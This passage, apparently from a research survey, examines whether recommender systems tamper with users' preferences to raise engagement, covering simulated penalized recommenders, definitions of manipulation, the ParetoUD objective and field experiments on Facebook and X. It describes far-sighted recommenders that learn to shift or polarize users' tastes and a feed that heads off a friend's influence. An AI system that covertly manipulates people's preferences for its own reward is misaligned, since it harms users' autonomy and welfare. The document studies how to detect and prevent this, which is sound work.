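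D is also an unusual distance because it can be negative and covers only what the user picks. If a political feed destroyed a user's interest in sport without changing her interest in politics, and she picked only politics, D would not measure the loss.

### What the penalized recommenders did

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users whose preferences are directions on a circle. These preferences start near 130 degrees. Users choose less randomly when their preferences are near 80 degrees, and especially near 270, which makes engagement higher there. They adapt their preferences to what they expect to see, and they overestimate how much future slates will resemble the current one. Under random recommendations, their preferences mostly drift toward 80 degrees.

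The researchers trained recommenders with a discount factor of 0 or 0.99, with and without the penalty. The table gives the average total value of users' picks, judged by each set of preferences.

| Recommender | Actual preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Far-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
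| Far-sighted, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The far-sighted recommender without a penalty concentrated users' preferences around 270 degrees, where users picked items they would originally have valued at roughly zero. The myopic recommender shifted preferences in the same direction, but less strongly. Later engagement had no weight in its objective, so this drift occurred without a long-term incentive. Carroll and colleagues take this as a reason not to rely on myopia.

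With the penalty, the far-sighted recommender kept users much closer to both baselines. It also did better than the penalized myopic recommender, whose behavior the researchers call somewhat arbitrary. A penalty on future shifts can't do much for a system that doesn't look ahead, so planning makes the penalty more effective, even though it also creates the incentive to tamper.

Carroll and colleagues say that the penalty slightly reduces engagement, but engagement fell by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, which few companies would consider slight. The penalized system's lead in the last column is unsurprising, because the researchers trained it to maximize that sum. The separate columns and the forecast paths of users' preferences are better evidence, because they show that the system stayed near the baselines while still getting most of the engagement.

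These recommenders trained on the true rules of the simulation. A company would have to use the learned user model instead, so the researchers repeated the far-sighted runs that way. Under the true rules, the penalized recommender scored 15.52 and the unpenalized one 3.36. The learned model's estimates were 15.15 and 7.17, which ranked the two correctly but put the manipulative, unpenalized recommender's score at about twice its true value. Such an overestimate is worrying because a designer would use the estimate to decide whether a system is safe to release.

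The researchers acknowledge that they chose a setting where a far-sighted system would act on its incentive to manipulate, and that real users' preferences probably change in more complicated ways.

### Holding preferences still

A penalty can give the recommender an incentive to keep users' preferences from changing. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) examines an objective that rewards only keeping preferences the same. The reward at each step is pₜ·p₀, which is highest when the user's current preferences, pₜ, point in the same direction as her original ones, p₀.

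Always showing a user the available item closest to her original tastes does not preserve those tastes in the paper's model, because people move toward what they see. Suppose her tastes lie between jazz and blues, slightly nearer jazz. If the system plays only jazz, she becomes a jazz fan. To keep her tastes where they started, it has to mix the two so that their effects cancel out. The best schedule depends on how she has responded so far, and the paper notes that computing it quickly becomes unwieldy. A system that is good at keeping preferences constant must therefore be able to predict how each item will change them, which is the same skill it would need to manipulate them.

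The user who prefers cats shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the system plans for two days and counts real clicks, and the designers subtract 7 points if she prefers pandas on the second day. This penalty is simpler than the one Carroll and colleagues use. In one case, only the system influences her. In the other, a friend will persuade her overnight to prefer pandas unless the system shows her the post about how dull pandas are, which lowers its total by 0.1. The path-specific system uses a fixed state, so it plans as though she will still prefer cats.

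| Situation and plan | Real clicks | Clicks minus penalty | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No friend: cats on both days | 1.94 | 1.94 | 1.94 |
| No friend: pandas first | 4.58 | 1.78 | 1.63 |
| Friend: cats first | 5.97 | −1.03 | 1.94 |
| Friend: pandas first | 7.00 | 0.00 | 1.63 |
| Friend: cats and the post against pandas | 1.84 | 1.84 | 1.84 |

A system that counts only clicks starts by showing pandas, with or without the friend. The penalty prevents this when there is no friend, but with a friend, the system's best plan is to turn the user against pandas before the friend can persuade her. Like the TI-ignoring system, the path-specific system shows cats, does not interfere with the friend, and follows the user's new tastes the next day.

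A smaller penalty doesn't help here. The designers need a penalty above about 6.6 to stop the system from starting with pandas when there is no friend, but any penalty above about 5.2 makes thwarting the friend worthwhile for the system. A suitable penalty might exist with other numbers.

It might help more to penalize only departures from the preferences she would have had under a random feed. If the designers' model predicted that the friend would persuade her to like pandas, that change would incur no penalty. But if the friend then canceled, the model would still predict that she would like pandas, and the system could reduce its penalty by persuading her itself.

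### Not trying to influence, and still influencing

Ward and colleagues write that penalties of this kind "try not to influence", while path-specific objectives "don't try to influence". They make the same criticism of the penalties, that they leave the system with an instrumental control incentive on the user's preferences and could lead it to discourage new interests. Carroll and colleagues also say they don't want a system that actively keeps preferences static, which is partly why they combine several measures.

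Path-specific objectives have the opposite weakness of permitting feedback loops such as echo chambers. Suppose a user likes jazz slightly more than blues, and each track she hears makes her like its genre a little more. A path-specific system with a fixed state plays jazz because it suits her present tastes. At its next decision her taste for jazz is stronger, so it plays jazz again. After a few hundred tracks she may have no interest in blues, even though the objective gave the system no credit for changing her tastes.

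If the system kept using her original tastes instead of updating them at each decision, it would not respond to her growing preference for jazz, which would break part of this loop. But it would also ignore interests she developed on her own, and if her original tastes favored jazz, it would still keep playing jazz. In the news site experiment, the score used users' original interests, but the networks kept learning from users' current clicks, so the recommendations could still follow changes in those interests.

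Carroll and colleagues (2024) use a broader definition that also counts by-products, because they wanted a conservative test. Under that definition, the system that plays jazz could still have an incentive to influence the user.

Ward and colleagues suggest combining path-specific objectives with a penalty, but warn that the penalty would bring back some of the bad incentives. Whether to add one depends on how much ordinary recommendations change people's preferences. If preferences are fairly stable, a path-specific system will have small side effects, and a penalty would mostly add an incentive to interfere with preferences. If ordinary recommendations can change preferences a lot, removing the incentive to change them isn't enough, and designers also need something that responds to the drift.

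Mistakes in the user model also affect the methods differently. A penalty works only if the model correctly predicts how the system's recommendations will change people, and a system trained against the model can exploit any shift the model fails to predict. A path-specific objective with a fixed state doesn't need that prediction. If the fixed state gets the user's present tastes wrong, she receives worse recommendations, but the system still gains nothing by changing her.

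*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) objects to both methods because neither accounts for which preference changes users would welcome.

### Closer to real data

Both 2022 papers tested their methods on simulated users who followed rules the researchers had written. Later simulations use more real data but address somewhat different questions.

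In *Understanding or Manipulation*, Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022) built a framework called Mirror to measure manipulation in existing recommendation algorithms. Each simulated user first rates every item by itself, before any recommendations, and these ratings serve as the user's original preferences. The algorithm then trains on users' responses, and the researchers check how many clicks go to users' original favorites and how far their preferences have moved. Two of the four test environments use hand-written rules, and the other two use models of user behavior built from data.

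Algorithms that got more clicks generally had a smaller share of them on users' original favorites. Algorithms that used a user's recent behavior also changed users' preferences more. Some algorithms exploited comparisons within a single list, where an item looks better beside a similar but worse one. A lower share of clicks on favorites is not always evidence of tampering, since a good recommender also introduces people to things they didn't know they would like.

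In their experiments, algorithms trained on records from a more manipulative recommender tended to be more manipulative. This matters for both remedies, because a company that estimates preferences or safe baselines from its own logs could build past manipulation into its estimates. Asking users to rate each item beforehand would avoid this, but it works only in simulation because real users wouldn't have the patience.

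In *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024) penalize the consumption of harmful content rather than preference change itself. Their objective balances this harm against clicks, while accounting for the effect of recommendations on users' interests. In simulations of movie viewers that started from real data, their method combined a high click rate with low harm better than the alternatives did. The penalty creates no incentive to keep harmless tastes constant, but it requires designers to say which content is harmful, and Farquhar and colleagues developed their method for cases where nobody can specify such things.

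Simulations may also leave out features of real platforms that affect the results. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) criticizes many studies of feedback loops for using only explicit ratings, testing few algorithms and never retraining the recommender. The lack of retraining is especially relevant here because retraining is how changes in users affect later recommendations.

Measuring a baseline on a live platform can change the recommender whose influence engineers are trying to measure. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) studies a platform that temporarily boosted certain reminder videos late at night. Users' responses to the boosted videos can enter the recommender's training data and so affect what it shows after the boost ends. The same could happen if a company gave some users a random feed for a month to measure natural preference shifts, unless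 engineers kept those users' responses out of the training data.

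## Which changes in preferences count as tampering

Designers who penalize preference shifts, or leave them out of a recommender's score, still have to decide which shifts they want to prevent. Three cases show why this is hard:

- A news feed shows a reader a sound argument against a tax she supports, and she changes her mind.
- A feed narrows a user's political interests until he clicks on the same kind of post almost every time.
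- A music service keeps adding jazz to a listener's playlists. She doesn't care for it at first, but a year later she is glad she discovered it.

Any of the three changes could be preference tampering, because that depends on why the system caused the change, though most people would object only to the narrowing. If the feed learned to show the argument because opponents of the tax click more, it tampered with the reader's preferences, even though the argument was good. If the narrowing is only a by-product of showing the user what he likes, it is drift, however bad it is for him. The definition of tampering therefore doesn't separate harmful changes from welcome ones.

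### Intent and covertness

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) find four elements in earlier definitions of manipulation: an incentive to influence someone, intent, covertness and harm. Ward and colleagues use a shorter definition, "intentional and covert influence".

Carroll, Chan and colleagues attribute intent to a system, even one without a mind, if its behavior makes sense as the result of reasoning or planning about some objective. This definition excludes accidents, such as a harmful post that a system shows once while trying posts at random.

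A test based on intent is difficult to apply. Hal Ashton's definition requires the system to have alternatives, be able to observe whether the result occurs, foresee that its action will cause the result, and benefit from it. Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated recommender learned to polarize partisan users and benefited from doing so. But it observed only clicks, and it used Q-learning, which has no explicit model of the world for foreseeing results. The clearest simulated example of tampering may therefore not meet the definition. The adaptation test of Kenton and his coauthors might work better, since a system that adjusts its behavior to keep its influence over a person appears to be planning.

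*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) describes how lawyers can instead impute intent to a system from its designers' aims, the product's purpose, or foreseeable effects. On the last ground, a company that could have foreseen the narrowing would be responsible for it, whether or not its algorithm had planned it.

Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change her. Carroll, Chan and colleagues call influence persuasion if she knows about it and agrees to it, and coercion if she knows about it but doesn't agree. The reader of the tax article knows that its author wants to persuade her, though she may not know why the feed chose it. The jazz listener may not have noticed that the service was changing her taste, so judging by covertness groups the jazz with the narrowing.

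*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) adds that the system must be steering the user toward an objective hidden from her. Objectives are easier to disclose than algorithms, so a platform could tell users that its feed maximizes clicks. By this definition, the feed would no longer be manipulating them, but it could narrow their interests just as much.

Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, give guilt trips as an example of manipulation that need not be covert. The target of a guilt trip often knows exactly what the other person is doing, and it works anyway.

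In a comment on the post by Ward and colleagues, a reader objects that covertness depends on the person and on social norms. The post counts appeals to a user's biases and emotions as covert, but almost anything appeals to somebody's biases. This is a good objection to that way of recognizing covertness, but it is weaker against a definition based on awareness, because whether a particular listener knows about an influence is a fact about her. Under that definition, though, the same playlist can be covert for one listener and open for another, and it is hard to find out which. Researchers can ask users whether they know about the influence, but users may be wrong about how the system works, and being asked may prompt them to say yes.

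### Distance from a baseline

Another approach is to ignore motives and compare the user's preferences with how they would have developed otherwise. Carroll and colleagues (2024) say that a policy influences a user if it changes the probabilities of the paths her preferences might take, compared with a policy of doing nothing.

By this test, all three cases probably count as influence. Without the recommender, the reader might never have come across the argument, and the listener might never have heard much jazz. But we can't use the test to tell whether a change is good or bad. Carroll, Chan and colleagues mention systems that choose the order of math exercises, which are useful only because they change what students believe. A person can also ask a recommender to influence her in that way.

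Using the preferences people would have developed without the recommender as a baseline involves a value judgment. If people would have become more polarized without it, a system that stays close to the baseline lets them become just as polarized. Designers also have to decide whether "without the recommender" means a chronological feed, a competitor's feed or no platform at all.

The caps on influence that Kanwal and Tran propose also rely on a baseline. Slightly simplified, their constraint on a policy π is:

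Δ(t) = d(E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀])

Σ Δ(t) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δₘₐₓ for every t

The symbols have these meanings:

- π₀ is the baseline policy.
- E[θₜ | π] is the user's expected preferences at step t under the policy π.
- d is a measure of distance, so Δ(t) is the gap between her expected preferences under the two policies.
- B is the budget for the sum of these gaps over the whole period.
- δₘₐₓ is the largest gap the designers allow at any one step.

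Suppose taste for jazz is measured from 0 to 1. A listener would stay at 0.1 under the baseline, but the service soon raises her to 0.5, a gap of 0.4. If she stays there for a year, the weekly gaps add up to nearly 21. If a feed holds someone's politics 0.8 away from the baseline for ten weeks and his views then return to it completely, the total is only 8. Lasting changes therefore use up the most budget, including changes people are glad of.

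In the formula, δₘₐₓ limits distance from the baseline, although Kanwal and Tran describe it as a limit on the speed of change. With δₘₐₓ at 0.3, a user's preference could move from 0.3 below the baseline to 0.3 above it in a single step. Even a slow drift in one direction would eventually exceed the limit.

A constraint on expected values can also miss large changes in preferences. Suppose a feed turns a moderate user into a left-wing partisan half the time and a right-wing partisan the other half. His expected position is still in the middle, so the gap is zero and the constraint allows the change. Designers could fix this by comparing the full distribution of outcomes instead of the average.

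These limits also don't distinguish a sound argument from a misleading one if both shift the reader's preferences equally far. A separate constraint in the same paper requires that a system not increase, on average, the factual errors in beliefs that shape a person's preferences. This constraint would rule out a false argument against the tax but allow a sound one. But a policy must satisfy every constraint, so an excellent argument could still break the limit on distance.

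Kanwal and Tran let designers choose the budget, the cap and the baseline. For education, they suggest comparing the system with a human tutor. They acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention doesn't suit cases such as addiction, where leaving the person's preferences alone may do harm.

### What the user would endorse

Ashton and Franklin, in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that causal analysis alone is not enough to separate welcome changes in preferences from unwelcome ones. Two listeners might come to like jazz in the same way, but one is glad of the change and the other wishes it hadn't happened. To tell these cases apart, designers need to know the listeners' meta-preferences, meaning their preferences about their own preferences.

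People have preferences about what they like now and what they will like in future. A guilty pleasure, for example, is something a person likes but wishes she didn't. One of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, so a recipe service that changed this would benefit him. People also care how a change happens, and generally welcome changes that come from their own learning and experience but object when somebody else brings about the same change without their permission.

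Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could predict how an item would change a user and ask for her consent before showing it. They compare this to film classification, which warns viewers about a film's content. Like a penalty on preference shifts, this would require a model of how people change.

The reader's change of mind about the tax probably passes this test, since most people want good arguments to persuade them. The jazz listener's case is harder because the answer depends on when someone asks her. She has no wish to like jazz beforehand, but a year later she approves of the change.

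Kanwal and Tran use the later judgment in a constraint that limits how dissatisfied a person may be with the whole course of events, judged by her preferences at the end. The jazz example satisfies this constraint, but the narrowing example might too, because a user whose interests have narrowed may be content. Ashton and Franklin acknowledge a similar weakness in their proposal. A recommender could change a user's meta-preferences first and then change her preferences with her approval. They believe that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, but say that nobody knows how easy they would be to change.

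It may help to ask users both before and after a change. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest that Meta could ask people how much time they want to spend on Facebook next month, and that a platform could also ask afterward whether they approve of a change. If a change needs approval both times, the narrowing fails unless the user wanted it from the start. The new taste for jazz passes if the listener had said she wanted to broaden her taste, but fails if she had never thought about it. That seems too strict, because people often can't want a taste before they have some experience of it. Platforms also have a conflict of interest when a user wants to spend less time on them, and there may be some meta-preferences that no company should serve.

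### Which self should judge

Carroll and colleagues (2024) model the disagreement between a person's earlier and later judgments with a dynamic reward Markov decision process. It extends the usual Markov decision process with a set Θ of cognitive states the user might be in and a separate reward function R_θ for each state. Every reward function can score every action, including actions the system takes while the user is in a different state. The model can therefore represent a person's objection today to how the system might treat her after she has changed.

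A problem is normatively ambiguous if no policy is best by every reward function. The designers then have to choose which reward functions count. They can add θ to the ordinary state so that a single reward function covers everything, but this only makes the choice implicitly, usually in favor of whatever the user wants at each moment.

In one example, an AI personal trainer can nudge a woman named Diana to exercise or leave her alone. A nudge makes her energized at the next step, and leaving her alone makes her tired. When she is tired, she values being left alone at 10 and a nudge at −100. When she is energized, she values being left alone at −100 and a nudge at 100.

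The paper compares eight objectives. Suppose that Diana starts out tired, the trainer acts once a day for three days, and it either never nudges her or always does. The totals are:

| Objective | Whose preferences count | Never nudge | Always nudge | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Diana's on each day | 30 | 100 | Nudge |
| Final reward | Diana's at the end | 30 | 300 | Nudge |
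| Initial reward | Diana's at the start | 30 | −300 | Leave alone |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had without the trainer | 30 | −300 | Leave alone |
| Constrained real-time reward | Diana's on each day, but the trainer may not change them | 30 | Forbidden | Leave alone |
| Myopic reward | Diana's on the current day, ignoring later days | 10 | −100 | Leave alone |
| Privileged reward | Those of whichever Diana the designers trust | 30 (tired) or −300 (energized) | −300 (tired) or 300 (energized) | Depends on the designers |
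| ParetoUD | All of them | Allowed | Forbidden | Leave alone |

Final reward gives the system the most freedom to influence people, because their initial preferences don't count. The trainer would nudge Diana even if it had only one day, since the energized Diana by the end of it would give the nudge a reward of 100. Under real-time reward, nudging totals 0 over two days and leaving her alone totals 20, so nudging has the higher total only over three days or more. Carroll and colleagues (2024) prove a more general result for problems with two reward functions and a change that the system can't undo. If the long-run average reward after the change is clearly higher than the best available without it, a system that maximizes real-time reward over a long enough period will always influence the user.

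Optimizing for a person's initial reward function can lock them into it, though it looks safer. If Diana had started out energized, the trainer would keep nudging her indefinitely, even if she later became tired and wanted it to stop. Updating the reward function periodically may not help, because a person the system has kept in one state will keep asking for more of the same.

Initial reward can also push people away from the preferences it is meant to serve. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate living as one. An assistant that serves his initial ambition urges him to become a poet and keeps him at it while he is miserable. The assistant influences him without an instrumental control incentive, since his later misery has no effect on its score. Natural shifts reward fails here too, because without the assistant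 he would have kept his ambition.

ParetoUD is the paper's own proposal, and the UD stands for "unambiguous desirability". A policy qualifies only if each of the person's possible selves considers it at least as good as doing nothing:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ

Here EU_θ(π) is the expected total reward of policy π by the reward function R_θ, and π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. Among the policies that qualify, the system picks one that can't be improved for one self without becoming worse for another. For Diana, each nudge lowers the tired self's total by 110, so the trainer can never nudge her. Constrained real-time reward is similarly restrictive, and in most of the paper's examples it allows only doing nothing. Both objectives avoid harmful influence largely by making the system useless when a person's selves disagree.

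The same numbers also fit a story in which a feed replaces the trainer, conspiracy theories replace the nudges, and Diana becomes Bob, who doesn't want to see such content but would want it if he became a believer. Many people would approve of nudging Diana, but almost nobody would approve of converting Bob. Because the two problems are mathematically identical, no objective that uses only these numbers can treat them differently. The jazz and the narrowing could have these numbers too. Carroll and colleagues (2024) grant that a fuller model might include whatever distinguishes the stories, but doubt that anyone could get all of that information from people in practice.

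The result for real-time reward also depends on comparing the strength of feelings across selves, which philosophers dispute. If the energized Diana's values were 10 and −10 instead of 100 and −100, the reward from always nudging her would total −80 over three days, and the trainer would leave her alone. ParetoUD doesn't have this problem, because it compares each self's total only with that same self's total under inaction.

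The tax argument may be an easier case because it changes the reader's beliefs. If she always wanted whatever tax policy works best, her goal hasn't changed. Carroll and colleagues (2024) think changes in belief generally shouldn't count as changes in the reward function, although current methods for learning rewards from people can't reliably separate the two. They suggest an objective could score actions by what the person would want if her beliefs were correct. That objective wouldn't reward the system for deceiving her, but someone would have to decide which beliefs are correct.

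### Control over the recommendations

The tests so far all judge how the user has changed. Researchers can also ask how much power she has over what the system shows her. Sharma, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns*, define this power causally, by how her recommendations would change if she or other people behaved differently.

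One of their measures, future reachability, is the highest probability with which a user can get the system to recommend item j after k steps by choosing her ratings:

max over f₁, …, fₖ of E[P(Aₜ₊ₖ = j | do(Oₜ = f₁(Aₜ), …, Oₜ₊ₖ₋₁ = fₖ(Aₜ₊ₖ₋₁)))]

Aₜ is what the system recommends at step t, Oₜ is her rating of it, and each f is a rule for turning a recommendation into a rating. The "do" means that the calculation sets her ratings by these rules, whatever she would really have given. Past reachability is based on what the system would recommend today if she had given different ratings to the items she actually saw. Stability is high if other users can barely affect her recommendations by changing their own ratings.

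Suppose a user's feed is full of cat videos. Sharma and colleagues don't consider this a violation of her agency if rating the early ones badly would have led to a more varied feed. They do consider it a violation if she now starts rating dog videos highly and still gets only cat videos.

They tested the measures on a public set of about a million film ratings from 6,040 people. Matrix factorization, a standard method that describes each user and film by a short list of numbers, gave users more reach than a neural network that also uses the order of ratings. But it also made their recommendations easier for others to disturb. The paper is inconsistent about randomness. In the experiments, users could raise a film's chance of being recommended by a larger factor when recommendations were less random, but the conclusion states that more randomness increases reach.

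These measures don't detect the narrowing because they cover the user's control over the feed but not its influence on what he wants. He could get other posts by rating his usual ones badly, but he no longer wants to. Kanwal and Tran want a measure of control that includes how a person's own preferences develop, but give no formula for one. Reachability is still useful alongside endorsement, since a listener's approval of jazz means more if she could easily have made the service stop playing it.

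Users may be able to steer a recommendation algorithm and still not find it worth the effort. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) studies users whose behavior doesn't match what they want. It borrows terms from psychology to model each user as a rational "system 2" that decides whether to engage with an item and an impulsive "system 1" that determines for how long. The algorithm maximizes the length of engagement.

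In one example, a listener wants calm music while she works, but she is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. Once she starts on the singer, she listens for a long time, so the platform prefers to play the singer. She can signal what she wants only by refusing. If listeners like her are too rare to change what the algorithm plays by default, she will refuse only if

1 / (1 − γ) > r_b / (r_b − r_a)

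Here r_b is the value of calm music to her, r_a is the value of the singer, and γ is her discount factor, not the algorithm's. The left side is roughly the number of steps she looks ahead.

If calm music is worth 10 to the listener and the singer is worth 8, she loses 8 by refusing the singer once and then gains 2 at every later step, so she benefits from refusing only if she looks more than five steps ahead. If the singer is worth 9, she has to look more than ten steps ahead. A less patient listener accepts the singer every time, and the algorithm keeps playing what suits the platform.

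A button for showing disinterest makes this easier. Suppose the nuisance of pressing it takes 0.5 off her payoff, and the singer holds her attention twice as long as calm music does. She can then press the button and still accept the singer almost half the time, which is worth about 3.5 to her while she is signaling, instead of nothing. She needs to look only 3.25 steps ahead instead of five.

The listener's tastes never change in this model, so a platform can serve someone badly without any drift or tampering. But the threshold depends on her patience, which a recommender might affect. If short, stimulating content made her less patient, she could lose control of her recommendations even though she still had all the same options. Shirali also assumes that the listener knows how much she values each kind of music and that the algorithm starts with an accurate model of how each type of user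 behaves. A real listener would have to learn what she values while the platform was still learning how users behave, so she would probably find it harder to steer her recommendations than the formula suggests.

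## Evidence from real users and deployed recommenders

Most of the evidence so far comes from diagrams, equations and simulated users. For a real platform to tamper with preferences, its recommendations must change what people want, its training must be able to reward that change, and the system must cause the change because of the reward. Each of these conditions needs separate evidence. Several large experiments on real users test whether feeds change people, but they can't show why a system chose the posts that changed them.

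Most of the large experiments also measure political attitudes, such as how warmly people feel toward the other party, but a recommender's clicks depend on users' content preferences, such as a taste for jazz or for angry posts. Someone may become more hostile to a party without wanting more posts about it, or develop a taste for political posts without changing their views.

### Telling people what they will like

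A small laboratory study comes closer to measuring taste. Cheung, Shih and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data*, recruited 30 adults and analyzed data from 28. About three months earlier, the participants had rated 64 songs from 1 to 9, and the researchers kept each person's 15 favorites and 15 least favorites. Before each ten-second excerpt, participants received a message predicting that they would like or dislike the song. The messages came from three supposed recommendation systems, which were right 80%, 50% or 20% of the time. Nobody told the participants these rates, but they trusted the more accurate systems more from the first ten songs onward.

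Telling a listener that she would dislike a song she actually liked lowered her rating by 0.78 points, and telling her that she would like a song she disliked raised it by 0.55 points. The effect of trust was less clear. The main analysis showed no sign that the messages had more influence when they came from a more accurate system. When the researchers adjusted for differences between songs, predictions of dislike lowered ratings by 0.26 points more in the most accurate system than in the least accurate one, but predictions of liking showed no such difference.

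Predictions of liking matter more here because a recommender rarely shows people things it predicts they will dislike. Those predictions seemed to affect ratings about equally whether or not people trusted the system, so listeners may have just moved their ratings toward the number the message suggested. They gave each rating right after the excerpt, so the study shows an effect on immediate judgments but doesn't test for lasting changes in taste.

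### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

The largest field experiments come from a collaboration between Meta and outside academics during the 2020 US election. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months instead of the usual ranked one, in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*. Iyer (2023) summarizes what changed in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. On Facebook, the share of content from politically like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 48.1%, and the share from sources on the other side fell from 20.7% to 18.7%. Uncivil content fell by almost half, while content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds. People spent less time on both platforms, but their polarization, political knowledge and turnout did not differ significantly from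 those of people who kept the ranked feed. In another of the project's experiments, removing reshared posts from Facebook feeds also made no significant difference to polarization.

Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested the echo chamber theory more directly. For three months, they reduced how much some of their 23,377 participants saw from like-minded friends, pages and groups. These sources made up 36.2% of what those participants saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group. The researchers found no measurable effect on eight attitudes, including ideological extremity and dislike of the other party. They could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, a change that would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th.

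Participants engaged less with like-minded content in total, but they engaged with a larger fraction of the like-minded posts they saw. This does not rule out that a steady supply of such posts had built up their taste for them and that the smaller supply weakened it. A weaker taste might lower the fraction, but the posts that still reached participants were probably the ones that Facebook's ranking scored highest, which could have raised it.

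These null results are precise, but they come from testing a limited change. Political content made up only 6.9% of what the median Facebook user saw. Stable attitudes also generally don't respond to short-term changes in a product, according to an analysis by Tech Policy Press. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager who disclosed internal company documents, objected to the timing in an article carried by Stars and Stripes (2023). She said that thousands of users had already joined enormous groups by the fall of 2020, and that posts from those groups would have filled a chronological feed too. If she is right, the experiment measured the effect of removing ranking after years of use, which may differ greatly from the effect of introducing it.

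### Turning X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the effects of switching between a chronological feed and an algorithmic one, in both directions. In 2023, X let users choose between the two, and 76% of the participants were using the algorithmic feed when the study began. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people finished. The table gives the effects of switching, in standard deviations, compared with people who started on the same feed and stayed there.

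| Outcome | Turning the algorithm on | Turning it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views of the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All views on policy and current news combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and hostility to the other party | 0.00 | 0.00 |

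Turning the algorithm on had statistically significant effects on all the outcomes except the last, while turning it off had no statistically significant effects. The algorithmic feed therefore changed opinions on current issues but not party loyalty, and returning to a chronological feed did not reverse the change.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. Those who switched to the algorithmic feed became more likely to follow conservative activists. In a chronological feed, the share of posts from conservative accounts would have been 9 percentage points higher for them than for people who had never switched. People still follow those accounts after the algorithm is turned off, which could also help explain the null results at Meta.

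Following an account is fairly good evidence of a content preference, since the user is choosing to see more from that source. But the posts keep coming even if the user loses interest, so the list of followed accounts may reflect preferences the user no longer has.

The two directions may not be comparable, because people had chosen their original feeds themselves, and those who choose a chronological feed may react differently to an algorithm. Adjusting for age, education and similar traits did not remove the asymmetry, but differences in personality could still explain it. The effects also depend on what this algorithm promoted in 2023. It made conservative posts 2.9 percentage points more common and posts from news organizations 15.5 points less common. The experiment doesn't show whether the algorithm promoted conservative posts because they brought engagement or for some other reason.

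### Moving hostile posts up and down

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested a change to how one kind of content was ranked on X, leaving the rest of the ranking alone. *Science* published the study in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 participants installed a browser extension that could reorder their feeds as they loaded. A language model checked political posts for eight attitudes, such as hostility toward the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship, and flagged any post that expressed at least four.

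After three days without changes, the extension ran for a week. In one experiment, it pushed flagged posts far down the treatment group's feeds, which reduced the group's exposure to them by 91%. In the other, it added flagged posts and raised exposure by 23%. Each experiment had its own control group whose feeds were unchanged.

Participants rated their feelings toward the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than the control group, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. The 95% confidence intervals run from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees and from 0.17 to 4.79, so the true effects could be close to zero or about twice as large. Piccardi and colleagues compare each effect to roughly three years of change in American polarization. They measured the effects the day after the experiment ended, so the comparison does not show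 that this small shift lasted. Changes in anger and sadness appeared in surveys inside the feed but not in the final survey.

The difference from Meta's null results may come partly from the participants. Political posts made up 32% of what these X users saw before the intervention, and the researchers had screened out people whose feeds contained almost no politics. The intervention also targeted hostile content, whereas Nyhan and colleagues reduced all content from like-minded sources, including family photos.

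The engagement results matter more for the incentive to tamper. Neither experiment significantly changed how often people visited X, how long they stayed, or how often they liked or reposted the posts they saw. Flagged posts also got no more engagement than other political posts. The ranking changed people's feelings, but there is no sign that X would have gained from the change. Small gains are still possible, since people who saw fewer hostile posts liked 4.15% of posts, compared with 4.96% in the control group, and that experiment was too small to distinguish the difference from chance.

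### What companies train recommenders to increase

In published work on recommenders, researchers aim to raise several measures of engagement. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues list click-through rates, watch time, dwell time and visit frequency in *The Impact of Recommender Systems on Content Consumption and Production*.

These objectives create different incentives. A myopic system can pursue clicks or minutes watched, but not visits, because people come back hours or days after seeing a recommendation. Training for frequent visits means giving today's recommendations credit when the user returns later, whether she comes back because of good service, a new habit or a changed taste.

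Of the deployed systems described earlier, X scores the predicted responses to a single post, while YouTube's ranking model estimates long-term value. YouTube's objective could reward changing users' preferences, but it could also reward avoiding clickbait, and nothing published about it distinguishes between these effects.

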